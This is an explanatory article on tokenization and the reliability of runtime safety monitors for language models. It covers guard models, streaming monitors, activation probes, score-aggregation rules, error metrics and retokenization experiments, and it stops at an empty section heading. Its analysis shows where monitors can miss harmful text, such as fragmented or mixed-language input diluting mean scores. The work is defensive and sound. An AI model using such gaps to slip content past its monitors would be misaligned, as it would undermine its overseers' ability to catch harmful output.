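# Token boundaries and the reliability of runtime safety monitors

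## How text becomes tokens and where monitors read them

A runtime monitor checks a language model's inputs, outputs or internal activations for harmful content while people are using the model. When the monitor flags something, the operator can block the reply, cut it short or send it to a human reviewer.

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Each token is a word, a piece of a word, a character or a byte, and the model receives the tokens as a sequence of numbers. Nearly all monitors also work on tokens, either their own or those of the model they watch. Someone reading the text on a screen can't see how it was split, and the same visible sentence can reach a monitor as quite different token sequences. How stable the verdict is across these sequences may depend on the monitor's granularity, the unit on which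 it decides: a single token, a segment (a run of neighbouring tokens) or the whole sequence.

### How a tokenizer learns to cut

Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a method for compressing data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to machine translation, where systems limited to a list of 30,000 to 50,000 words could not produce any others. The procedure starts with single characters and a mark for the end of a word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The only setting is the number of merges, and the final vocabulary size is that number plus the size of the starting alphabet.

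Their toy training text has four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pair e + s occurs in "newest" and "widest", hence 6 + 3 = 9 times, and no pair occurs more often. (Two others tie with it; the program takes the one it counted first.) To cut a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the learned merges in the order in which it learned them. The word "lowest" does not occur in the training text. With "·" for the end of the word, it goes through the first five merges like this:

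| Merge | Pair joined | Count in training text | "lowest" after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | l o w e s t · |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w es t · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | l o w est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo w est· |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low est· |

The result is two tokens, "low" and "est·", for a word that was not in the tokenizer's training text. The procedure formed these pieces because they are frequent strings in that text. It uses no grammar, even though the pieces look like a stem and an ending. With a different training text, the word would be split elsewhere.

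Current tokenizers run the same loop on a much larger scale. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) reports that GPT-2 had about 50,000 tokens, Llama 3 has 128,000 and Gemma 3 has 262,000. Many tokenizers start from the 256 byte values instead of from characters. Merges usually stop at spaces, so a given word always receives the same tokens, though some recent tokenizers also learn tokens that span several words.

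A monitor may use WordPiece or Unigram while the model it monitors uses BPE. WordPiece, the tokenizer of Google's BERT, also builds its vocabulary by merging, but chooses each merge by how much it raises the likelihood of the training text. Unlike BPE, it splits a word by taking the longest vocabulary item that matches the start, then the longest that matches the start of what remains (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020, *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*). Unigram, which Kudo (2018) proposed in *Subword Regularization*, starts with a large vocabulary and estimates a probability for every item. It then repeatedly discards the items whose removal least reduces the likelihood of the training text, always keeping single characters. The probability of a split is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, and the tokenizer picks the most probable split. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization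 for Language Model Training* (2026) attributes Unigram's rarer use to its more difficult and resource-intensive implementation.

### One text, many token sequences

The canonical tokenization of a text is the token sequence that the tokenizer produces for it. It is rarely the only possible one. Kudo gives five ways to write "Hello World" with a single vocabulary, including `Hell|o| World` and `H|ello| World`, and notes that a translation model treats them as completely different inputs because it receives only the token IDs. A retokenization of a text is any valid, non-canonical token sequence that decodes to exactly the same text.

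Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, put this formally. For a string x and a vocabulary V, the set of valid tokenizations is

T(x) = { t ∈ V* : decode(t) = x },

where V* contains every finite sequence of vocabulary items. The canonical tokenization is one member of T(x). The toy vocabulary above is small enough to count the others. It can write the "low" of "lowest" in three ways (l o w, lo w, low) and the remainder in four (e s t ·, es t ·, est ·, est·), and no token straddles the two halves. That makes 3 × 4 = 12 valid sequences, of which eleven are retokenizations. The number grows exponentially with the length of the text, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, note, so for an ordinary paragraph nobody could list them all.

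Fragmentation, also called fertility, is the average number of tokens per word. In the toy training text it starts at 5.9, when every letter and end mark is a separate token, and five merges reduce it to 3.4. Real tokenizers have much lower fragmentation in English, but it varies widely across languages. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite a finding that the same content can need up to fifteen times more tokens in one language than in another. Ghosh and Jyothi found that the canonical tokenization of Qwen3, an open Chinese model, splits text almost character by character in nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Armenian. A monitor that makes a decision at each token therefore makes many more decisions about a Tamil message than about its English translation.

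### Code points, bytes and characters that look alike

Text is already a sequence of numbers before a tokenizer processes it. The Unicode standard gives each character a number, called its code point, and the UTF-8 encoding stores each code point as one to four bytes. Unaccented English letters take one byte each, while accented letters and letters in the Cyrillic and Devanagari scripts take two or more.

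The Unicode standard sometimes provides more than one way to encode what a reader sees as a single character. For example, Ç can be a single code point or a plain C followed by a combining cedilla, and the ohm sign has a separate code point from the Greek capital omega. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) treats such pairs as canonically equivalent, meaning that they should always look and behave the same. (This sense of "canonical" is unrelated to canonical tokenization.) A looser relation, compatibility equivalence, links characters with the same content but a different appearance, such as the ligature "ﬁ" and the letters f and i, or a superscript 5 and an ordinary 5.

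Normalization replaces equivalent spellings with one standard spelling. NFD splits composed characters into their parts, while NFC splits them and then recombines them. Both unify only canonically equivalent spellings. NFKD and NFKC work the same way but also erase compatibility differences, which loses information. For example, NFKC turns "2⁵" into "25". The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* FAQ recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers such as account names, especially where security is a concern.

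Normalization can change the length of a text, in the worst case turning one code point into eighteen, so a monitor that normalizes first and then reports a position must convert that position back to the original text. Joining two normalized strings does not always produce a normalized string, because an accent at the start of the second may combine with the last letter of the first. A monitor that receives text in pieces therefore cannot simply normalize each piece as it arrives.

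Several Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capitals look the same in most fonts but have different code points, and no normalization form merges them. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) point out in *UTF-8 Plumbing* that every tokenizer gives strings that only look the same different tokens, because their bytes differ. Mixed-script text, which combines characters from more than one writing system, is usually harmless, as when a Russian sentence includes an English brand name. A monitor that treated every mixture as suspect would therefore raise many false alarms.

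Older tokenizers replaced a character that had no token of its own with a marker for "unknown". Nearly all current ones fall back to bytes, and Firestone and colleagues sort them into two designs. Qwen, Llama 3 and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 use byte-level tokenizers, in which any string of bytes can be a token, even one that ends in the middle of a character. Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma 3 use byte-fallback tokenizers, in which every token consists of whole characters, except for a reserve of single-byte tokens that spell out whatever the vocabulary lacks. Gemma 3 writes a rare letter known from one fifteenth-century Slavonic manuscript as three single-byte tokens. Byte-level tokenizers also split letters that are much more common. With one of OpenAI's vocabularies, the first token of the *Rigveda* in Devanagari script contains only two of the three bytes of its first letter, so it doesn't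 correspond to any character.

Byte fallback lets a tokenizer encode any text, but the resulting tokens may not be useful. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) illustrates this with TinyLlama, a small open model, and Odia, a language of eastern India. Byte fallback leaves 0.0% of Odia characters unknown to the tokenizer, but 93.6% of the tokens carry no lexical content. An operator who checked a monitor's coverage of Odia by counting unknown characters would miss this problem.

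### Where a monitor can read

The oldest arrangement is a guard model, a separate classifier that receives the user's message or the monitored model's reply as plain text, splits it into tokens with its own tokenizer, and labels it safe or unsafe. A guard model works with any model, including one whose internals the operator cannot access, but it has to process the whole text again.

A streaming monitor evaluates text while it is still being generated. In the common design, a small output layer, called the head, sits on top of a classifier and produces a score after every token, so the operator can stop a reply before it is finished.

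An activation probe does without the text. On its way to predicting the next token, a language model computes long lists of numbers at every position, its hidden states, and a probe is a small classifier that takes these as its input. The Sing Team at Ant Group (2026), in *SingProbe Technical Report*, describe an open system of this kind, with versions for 29 open models. In simplified notation, its output at token t is

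sₜ = g(hₜ),

where hₜ joins the hidden states of several layers at that token and g is the lightweight classifier. The output has ten numbers: eight for the intent of the user's request, one for the safety of the reply so far and one for the risk that the reply contains invented facts. Since the model has computed the hidden states anyway, the team measured less than 0.5% of extra serving cost. The probe does need access to those states, and each model needs its own version.

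A monitor can be both streaming and a probe, as SingProbe is, because "streaming" describes when a monitor decides and "probe" describes what it reads. For tokenization, the important difference between monitors is whose tokens they use.

Suppose a user asks where the flour is, and the model replies: "The flour is on the lowest shelf." Suppose also that the model's vocabulary has no token for "lowest". It then generates nine tokens, with the bars marking the boundaries and each space belonging to the token after it:

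`The| flour| is| on| the| low|est| shelf|.`

Once the reply is complete, a guard model receives it as a string of characters and splits it into tokens using its own vocabulary. If that vocabulary includes "lowest", the reply becomes eight tokens. The guard model then returns one score for the whole reply, such as 0.02 on a scale where 1 means certainly harmful.

A streaming monitor with its own tokenizer has to start earlier. At the sixth token, the text so far ends in "low", and the monitor must either cut there and score the piece or wait in case the word continues. If it cuts, it will end up with "low" and "est" where its tokenizer, given the full sentence, would have produced "lowest". Firestone and colleagues prove that, in general, tokenizing two strings separately does not always give the same tokens as tokenizing them together. A streaming monitor that shares the monitored model's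 vocabulary can use the nine tokens as they arrive, so it doesn't have to decide where to cut.

The activation probe receives nine sets of hidden states, one for each token the model actually produced, and returns nine scores. Like the streaming monitor, it then needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the token scores into one verdict. None of the three monitors should flag this sentence, and presumably none would.

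### Three failures to keep apart

Changes in tokenization can harm a monitor in three ways, and a test for one of them may reveal nothing about the others.

A monitor's score becomes unreliable when it receives an *unfamiliar sequence*, a combination of tokens that hardly occurred in its training. Developers train language models almost exclusively on canonical tokenizations, so a retokenization is unfamiliar. Canonical sequences can also be unfamiliar if they contain a word in a poorly covered script that the tokenizer splits into bytes, a word with a lookalike letter, or a glitch token, which is a vocabulary item that the model handles abnormally, often because training rarely included it.

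A span is a labeled stretch of text, identified by its first and last characters. A monitor misplaces a span when it reacts to the right content but marks the wrong stretch. In the flour sentence, the word "lowest" occupies characters 21 to 26. A monitor that flags only the token "est" marks characters 24 to 26 and misses "low". If it flags both tokens, it marks characters 20 to 26, because the first token includes the space before the word. A one-character error is trivial for a moderator who reads the passage, but it counts as a mistake under a strict scoring rule. An automatic redaction that misses half a word may leave the harmful half in place. Monitors that judge only whole sequences cannot make this error because they don't mark spans.

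A mismatch occurs when the monitor and the monitored model use different tokens. This is always true of a guard model with a WordPiece vocabulary that watches a BPE model, and it is usually harmless, as with the eight and nine tokens above. It becomes a problem when only one of the two splits the text in a way it handles well. The model may then correctly interpret a request that the guard fails to recognise, or the guard may classify a cleanly split version of a text that the model received in fragments.

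Avoiding one of these failures can expose a monitor to another. A guard model that receives plain text always applies its own canonical tokenization, so it never sees the unfamiliar sequence when an input to the monitored model has been retokenized, but its tokens then differ from the ones that model processes. An activation probe works from the same tokens as the monitored model, which rules out a mismatch as long as the serving software does not decode and re-encode the text. However, if an unusual sequence changes the model's hidden states, it also changes the probe's input. Measurements are needed to determine which weakness is worse.

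### Measuring a monitor's errors

Take a test set of five harmful and ten harmless messages, with a monitor that gives each a score between 0 and 1:

- harmful: 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30
- harmless: 0.85, 0.50, 0.40, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02

The operator raises an alarm for every score above a threshold, here 0.55. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that pass as safe, here one of five, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, here one of ten, or 10%. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false alarms but increase misses, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

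For that reason, many evaluations fix the false-alarm rate first and then report the detection rate, which is 100% minus the miss rate. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, this monitor detects four of the five harmful messages, or 80%. If the operator tolerates no false alarms on the test set, the threshold has to rise to 0.85 and the detection rate drops to 40%. A service that receives millions of harmless messages a day needs a low false-alarm rate, and measuring a rate as low as 0.1% takes far more than ten harmless test items.

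AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The example has 5 harmful and 10 harmless items, which make 50 pairs. The two highest harmful scores exceed all ten harmless scores, the next two exceed nine each, and the last exceeds six, so the AUROC is 44/50, or 0.88. A monitor that scored at random would get about 0.5.

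F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, another name for the detection rate. It is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

At the threshold of 0.55, the monitor raises five alarms, four of them correct, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. Unlike recall, F1 depends on the share of harmful messages in the test set. If the test set had a hundred harmless messages instead of ten, the same monitor with the same 10% false alarm rate would raise ten false alarms, and F1 would fall to 0.42. F1 scores from test sets with different shares of harmful items are therefore not comparable. This is a problem because F1 is a common headline figure for guard models, and the Sing Team's main comparison also uses it.

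AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same even when a change of tokens makes a monitor miss harmful messages. If a change of tokens halved every score in the example, the AUROC would still be 0.88. But the highest harmful score would now be 0.475, and an operator who had left the threshold at 0.55 would miss all five harmful messages.

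## What follows from the arithmetic of token scores

Even if a monitor scores every token sensibly, its verdict can change when the same text is split differently into tokens, because the formula that combines the scores depends on the number of tokens. We can use counting and elementary probability to work out how large this effect could be before running an experiment.

### How many ways there are to cut a text

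A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps between neighbouring characters, and each gap either holds a token boundary or doesn't. The string therefore has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ segmentations. A four-letter word has three gaps, so it has at most 2³ = 8. For "time" they are:

`time`, `t|ime`, `ti|me`, `tim|e`, `t|i|me`, `t|im|e`, `ti|m|e`, `t|i|m|e`

A real vocabulary lacks many of the possible pieces, so the actual number of segmentations is usually lower. With its end mark, "lowest" has seven symbols and at most 2⁶ = 64 segmentations, but the toy vocabulary allows only 12 of them. For a byte-level tokenizer, n is the number of bytes, so a four-letter word in a script that needs three bytes per letter has up to 2¹¹ = 2,048 segmentations.

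There is no need to list the segmentations to count them. Let N(j) be the number of ways to write the first j symbols, with N(0) = 1. Then

N(j) = the sum of N(i) over every i < j for which symbols i + 1 to j form a vocabulary item.

For "lowest" and its end mark, this gives 1, 2, 3, 3, 6, 9 and finally 12. Ghosh and Jyothi use a diagram based on the same idea to draw retokenizations at random, each with equal probability. These draws tend to split text into short tokens. If a vocabulary contained every possible piece, a draw would on average place boundaries in half of the gaps between characters, and a typical token would be about two characters long. The twelve ways to write "lowest" average 4.5 tokens, while the canonical one has two. A random retokenization is therefore usually unfamiliar and longer than the canonical one, so a test that uses only such sequences can't show which property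 caused an error.

### What invariance would require

Ideally, the choice among these sequences would make no difference. Ghosh and Jyothi call this ideal tokenization invariance. Let f be a function that maps token sequences to outputs, such as hidden states or predictions. It is invariant if

f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂) for all t₁, t₂ ∈ T(x),

that is, whenever t₁ and t₂ decode to the same text x. The distance between f(t₁) and f(t₂) measures how far a model falls short.

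For a monitor, two scores are "≈" in practice when they fall on the same side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.55, scores of 0.54 and 0.56 for the same text lead to opposite verdicts, while 0.60 and 0.95 lead to the same one. An operator therefore needs to know how often verdicts change as well as how far scores move.

If the same text can be split into nine tokens or twenty, a monitor that scores every token produces nine scores or twenty, with no obvious way to pair them. Whether the verdicts agree depends on how the monitor aggregates the scores. Strictly speaking, invariance concerns only identical text, but the number of scores also differs when a message takes more tokens in one language than in another.

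### The rules that turn scores into a verdict

Let s₁, s₂, … be the scores of a text with T tokens, and let θ be the threshold. Published monitors use or train with the following rules:

| Rule | Condition for an alarm |
|---|---|
| Maximum | the largest sₜ ≥ θ |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + s_T) / T ≥ θ |
| Sliding-window mean | the largest mₜ ≥ θ, where mₜ = (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / m for a window of m tokens |
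| K highest windows | the average of the K largest mₜ ≥ θ |
| k flagged tokens | sₜ ≥ θ for at least k tokens, adjacent or not |
| Two in a row | sₜ₋₁ ≥ θ and sₜ ≥ θ for some t |

The maximum suits streaming monitors because a service can't retract its decision to stop a reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives this reason for using the highest score so far during training. *NExT-Guard* (2026) scores streaming monitors the same way, counting an example as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any time. The monitor in *SingProbe Technical Report* takes the maximum to judge the safety of a reply but the mean to judge the intent of the user's request.

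The 16-token window comes from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, who use it to train activation probes at Anthropic. Without it, they argue, one token with a spuriously high score could flag a whole exchange. In operation they replace the window with an exponential moving average,

eₜ = α sₜ + (1 − α) eₜ₋₁,

because it requires storing only one number between tokens. A larger α gives the average a shorter memory. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set α to 0.5 for one of their baseline probes, so the last four tokens carry 94% of the weight. Their own preferred design takes the highest of many weighted averages over ten tokens.

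In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) keep the 16-token window but train on the average score of the eight highest-scoring windows. They want several windows to support an alarm so that a few sensitive terms in a harmless scientific conversation don't dominate the result.

The last two rules count flags. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) stop a reply once k tokens have reached the threshold, and they try values of k from 1 to 10. To prevent spurious alarms, the streaming monitor in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) requires two neighbouring flags.

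The calculations below compare the rules using 1.3 tokens per word for text that a tokenizer splits coarsely and 4 for text that it splits finely. These figures are illustrative, as are the scores and error rates, except those taken from a source. The scores range from 0 to 1, although the published windows average logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities.

### More tokens give the maximum more chances

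Suppose that each token of a harmless text has an independent chance p of reaching the threshold. The maximum rule then raises a false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

If each token independently has a probability p = 0.0001 of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 4.9% for 500 tokens and 13.9% for 1,500. A text of about 385 words has 500 tokens at 1.3 tokens per word and 1,500 at 3.9, so the same number of words could be nearly three times as likely to trigger a false alarm.

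Deployed monitors have much lower rates. The Sing Team measured average false-alarm rates of 0.01% and 0.04% for replies on five largely harmless datasets, and Cunningham and colleagues' production system flagged 0.05% of traffic. At such low rates the formula is almost linear, so three times as many tokens would raise a rate of 0.05% to 0.15%. A service with a million messages a day would then have 1,500 alarms instead of 500.

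The extra tokens also make the monitor less likely to miss harmful text. If each token of a 20-word harmful passage has an independent 10% chance of reaching the threshold, splitting the passage into 80 tokens instead of 26 lowers the chance that the monitor misses it from 6.5% to 0.02%. Under these assumptions, finer splitting has much the same effect as lowering the threshold.

Part of this result doesn't depend on probability. If each score depends only on the text up to that point, and not on how the tokenizer split it, adding boundaries adds new scores and leaves the old ones unchanged. The maximum can therefore rise but can't fall.

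A monitor that checks at the end of each sentence avoids the extra chances of error that come from splitting the same text into more tokens. In the evaluation of *SentGuard* (2026), a guard model judges the reply so far after every sentence, and one wrong flag at any check counts as a false alarm. A reply of 20 sentences gets 20 checks, however many tokens it has. Longer replies still bring more chances of error, and fragmentation may still affect the guard's judgment at each check.

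### Averages over the text and over a window

The mean score does not depend on the total number of tokens. If every word splits into three times as many tokens and the scores stay the same, the mean also stays the same. But if some parts of a text split more finely than others, the mean gives those parts more weight.

Take a 200-word message with a 20-word harmful passage, and suppose that harmful tokens score 0.9 and all others 0.05:

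| Tokens per word | Harmful tokens | All tokens | Harmful share | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 throughout | 26 | 260 | 10% | 0.135 |
| 4 throughout | 80 | 800 | 10% | 0.135 |
| 1.3 in the passage, 4 elsewhere | 26 | 746 | 3.5% | 0.080 |
| 4 in the passage, 1.3 elsewhere | 80 | 314 | 25% | 0.267 |

With a threshold of 0.10, the monitor would miss the third message and catch the other three. Such a mixture can occur without any intent to evade the monitor, for instance when someone writes in a language that the tokenizer splits into many small tokens and quotes a passage in English. An operator who tested the monitor on each language separately would not find the problem.

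Long inputs also dilute the mean. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on inputs that can approach a million tokens. A mean probe missed 99.13% of attacks, and one probe based on maxima flagged 82.14% of harmless inputs.

A sliding window prevents this dilution because distant text drops out of the average. But its length is fixed in tokens, so the number of words it covers varies. A 16-token window covers about 12 words at 1.3 tokens per word but only 4 words at 4 tokens per word. This changes how many words high scores must span to trigger the monitor. With the scores from the table and a threshold of 0.5, the monitor triggers once the window contains nine high-scoring tokens, or about seven words of coarsely split text but little more than two of finely split text. The window doesn't limit the context the monitor can use, since each score can depend on everything before it.

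The alarm therefore comes sooner in finely split text, but the window protects less against isolated errors. Suppose the monitor mistakes one harmless word for a harmful one and scores each of its tokens 0.9. The window mean peaks at 0.10 if the word is one token and at 0.26 if it is four. In a script with three bytes per letter, a six-letter word becomes 18 tokens when the vocabulary contains none of its letters. Those tokens fill the window and push the mean to 0.9, so averaging no longer smooths out the error.

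Averaging the eight highest windows makes little difference for short runs of high tokens. A window ends at every position, so neighbouring windows share most of their tokens, and a single high token lies in up to 16 of them. Against a flat background, it raises all of these windows equally, so the average of the top eight equals the score of the top window. The same holds for any run of up to nine high tokens, unless the run is too close to the beginning or end of the text. Averaging is stricter than using the top window alone only for longer runs. Eight adjacent windows span 23 tokens, which is about 18 words at 1.3 tokens per word, or 6 words at 4 tokens per word. Averaging may still help during training by spreading the learning signal over more tokens. He and colleagues also add a penalty for uneven scores in harmless conversations, which addresses isolated spikes more directly.

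### Counting flagged tokens

Waiting for several flags lowers the false-alarm rate but can make that rate more sensitive to the number of tokens. With independent errors and p = 0.0001, as before, a monitor that requires two flagged tokens anywhere in the text has a false-alarm probability of 0.12% for 500 tokens and 1.0% for 1,500. Both are well below the values for the maximum, but tripling the tokens now multiplies the rate by about eight. When errors are rare and k flags are required, tripling the number of tokens multiplies the rate by roughly 3ᵏ.

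Fragmentation has a more direct effect if the monitor tends to give the same verdict to all the pieces of a word. Li and colleagues label whole words as harmful and copy each label to all of the word's tokens. A monitor that learned these labels perfectly would flag a harmful four-token word four times. With k = 4, that word alone would stop the reply, whereas it would take four single-token harmful words to do the same. Li and colleagues choose k on validation data, so that value suits the fragmentation of that data and may be too low for more finely split text.

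Under the two-in-a-row rule, a single flagged word can trigger an alarm only if it is split into at least two tokens. Suppose a harmless text has 385 words, each word has an independent 0.0001 chance of a false flag, and all tokens of a word are flagged together. If every word is one token, a false alarm requires two neighbouring words to be flagged by mistake, and its probability is about 0.0004%. If every word is two tokens, one mistakenly flagged word is enough, and the probability is 3.8%, roughly ten thousand times as high. Splitting the words further has no additional effect. The increase should be smaller in real monitors, since errors on neighbouring words are rarely independent.

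The rule could also miss a harmful word that occupies a single token. Qwen3Guard's training labels make this less likely because they mark every token as unsafe from the point where the harmful content begins. If the monitor has learned this pattern, it also flags the next token, and the rule delays the alarm by only one token. The rule could still miss the word if the reply ends immediately after it.

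### Dependent scores and trained monitors

The least realistic assumption in these calculations is that token scores are independent. Each SingProbe score judges the reply up to the current token, so two consecutive scores are based on almost the same text. Some training methods make the scores even more dependent on each other. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes its monitor during training whenever the risk score falls from one token to the next. *Kelp* (2025) similarly argues that once the text so far is unsafe, later tokens should not change the assessment back to safe.

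If scores never fell, the maximum would equal the last score. The number of tokens would no longer matter in itself, and the monitor would raise a false alarm only if it misjudged the text as a whole. Training discourages drops but doesn't rule them out, so real monitors probably lie somewhere between this case and fully independent scores.

The chance that at least one of T tokens triggers an alarm is at least p and at most T × p, regardless of how the tokens depend on one another. With p = 0.0001, it lies between 0.01% and 5% for 500 tokens, and between 0.01% and 15% for 1,500. The earlier results of 4.9% and 13.9% are therefore near the worst case for this value of p.

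Operators can avoid estimating the dependence between token errors by calibrating the threshold on whole texts. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) allows false alarms on at most 5% or 1% of 1,703 safe replies. Calibrating on whole texts accounts for both the correlation and the usual number of tokens, but only for text similar to the calibration set. If other replies contained three times as many tokens, a 1% rate would rise to 1 − 0.99³ = 3.0% if errors were independent, and stay at 1% if they all fell on the same replies. Such a difference would be hard to detect in the calibration data, because a 1% limit allows at most 17 false alarms, too few to estimate separate rates for many languages.

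The calculations also assume that finer splitting leaves the scores unchanged. Unfamiliar pieces might produce erratic scores, and p would then rise along with the number of tokens. A monitor trained on finely split text might instead learn to compensate. The first piece of a word often reveals little about the rest, so the monitor could keep its score low until the word is complete, and a four-token word would then produce one flag instead of four. The training loss of Cunningham and colleagues gives the most weight to the tokens that look most harmful, so it heavily penalizes a confident false peak in a harmless text. With enough finely split harmless text in the training data, this should suppress many of the extra peaks. Ghosh and Jyothi found that fine-tuning on varied tokenizations makes language models less sensitive to how text is split, which suggests that monitors could adapt similarly.

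Only experiments can show how much token boundaries affect a monitor's reliability. An experimenter would need to give a monitor the same text split into tokens in different ways, keep the threshold fixed, and record the token scores along with the verdicts. The scores would show how closely pieces of the same word agree and whether splitting harmless text more finely produces more false peaks. To separate the effect of unfamiliar tokens from that of having more tokens, the experimenter would also need retokenizations about as long as the canonical sequence.

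## Experiments that change the tokens and keep the text

If only the token boundaries in a text change, any change in a model's output must come from the boundaries. Researchers have used this design mainly to test how well language models answer questions, and rarely to test monitors. The results matter for monitors because guard models are usually language models with extra training, and activation probes depend on the hidden states of the model being monitored.

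### Twenty benchmarks in English

Zheng and colleagues tested three open instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning is the training stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each model answered the questions in 20 benchmarks, on subjects from school science to arithmetic, under three tokenizations: the canonical one, a random one that splits canonical tokens into smaller pieces, and one token per character. The models had no extra training on the non-canonical sequences. The table shows what share of its canonical score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

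| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some individual losses were much larger. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, random splits lowered OLMo's accuracy from 85.4% to 48.4%, while Qwen's fell only from 94.4% to 92.2%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the retention figures overstate how much of its ability OLMo kept.

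Scores generally fell as the splits became finer, but an unusual tokenization helped on some tasks. Llama's accuracy in matching computer code to a description rose from 68.6% to 82.9% with single-character tokens. Its accuracy in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, as people write them. An unfamiliar tokenization could therefore either increase or reduce a monitor's errors.

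The models also kept producing canonical tokens in their replies, however the prompt was tokenized. A monitor that reads only replies should therefore receive fewer unfamiliar token sequences than one that reads prompts.

This robustness depends on instruction tuning. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, gave garbled replies to prompts in single characters. At best, 32% of the words they wrote were among the 10,000 most common English words. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of instructions and responses. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama base model several times, changing one ingredient each time. The full procedure brought the share of common words to 79%. The share was 7% without the markers that separate instruction from response, and 18% when the markers were kept but the instructions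 and responses were replaced with ordinary passages cut in two. The model apparently needs both the markers and a real change of speaker.

Base models can recognise the words, however. When asked to repeat a word that arrived in unusual tokens, a Llama base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 92.0%. Both scored close to the 50% expected from guessing when they had to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but retokenized. The base model scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both models process retokenized text as if it were full of typos. The base model continues in the same style, while the instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the prompt looks like. This weakness of base models may matter little for a guard model, which only has to produce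 a label.

### Twenty-seven languages

English is a favourable case because it takes up much of a tokenizer's vocabulary. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the experiment in 27 languages on six tasks, randomly choosing among all valid token sequences for each text. Averaged over tasks and languages, Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9% of its canonical accuracy, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7%. When the text was split into single characters, the losses were 20.9%, 16.1% and 41.0%, respectively.

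Llama's loss under random splits is about twice the 12.3% in the English experiment, but the tasks and the method of drawing sequences also differ, so language can't explain the whole gap. Zheng and colleagues found that models kept more of their score on short-answer questions than on multiple-choice questions. Ghosh and Jyothi found the reverse, but they had only two short-answer tasks, one of them in mathematics.

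Ghosh and Jyothi ran a regression on science questions to test whether fragmentation predicts the damage. It estimates the chance of a correct answer after retokenization from whether the model answered the canonical version correctly and how many tokens per word that version had. The coefficient for fragmentation was negative in all four languages they report, at −1.11 in English, −0.97 in Chinese, −0.15 in Italian and −0.14 in Basque. If the regression used tokens per word without rescaling, one more token per word would cut the odds of a correct answer by two thirds in English but by only about 13% in Italian or Basque. More fragmented questions thus seem to be more fragile, though the size of the effect varies widely between languages. Questions with many rare words may also simply be harder.

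Random retokenizations tend to be longer than the canonical tokenization, so Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the test with sequences within 5% of the canonical length. They report that the gap largely persists, but their figures suggest that less than half of it does. In the 24 languages with results for slightly longer sequences, accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 points from 78.3%. It fell by 0.1 points in English, 5.3 in Arabic and 7.8 in Hungarian. Unrestricted retokenization lowered Qwen's accuracy on this benchmark by 6.5 points from the same canonical average. Moving the boundaries therefore reduces accuracy even when the length barely changes. The rest of the usual loss need not all come from length, since a sequence of nearly canonical length probably also has fewer boundaries in unusual places.

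The main comparison leaves out the nine languages that Qwen already splits almost into characters: Armenian, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu. Llama also does not officially support them. A typical Gujarati test sentence has about 13 valid token sequences in Qwen's vocabulary and about 10⁶⁰ in Gemma's. Many Armenian sentences have only one valid sequence in Qwen's vocabulary. Random retokenization lowered Qwen's accuracy on Bengali science questions from 57.7% to 52.6% and Gemma's from 65.6% to 53.8%.

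Qwen's tokenizer left little to change in Bengali, so this evidence does not show that Qwen is the more robust model for that language. If heavy fragmentation harms a model in these languages, the harm is already present with the canonical tokens, and retokenization provides no coarser sequence for comparison. An operator who wants to know how well a monitor works on Tamil or Gujarati needs a different test.

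### How a model puts words back together

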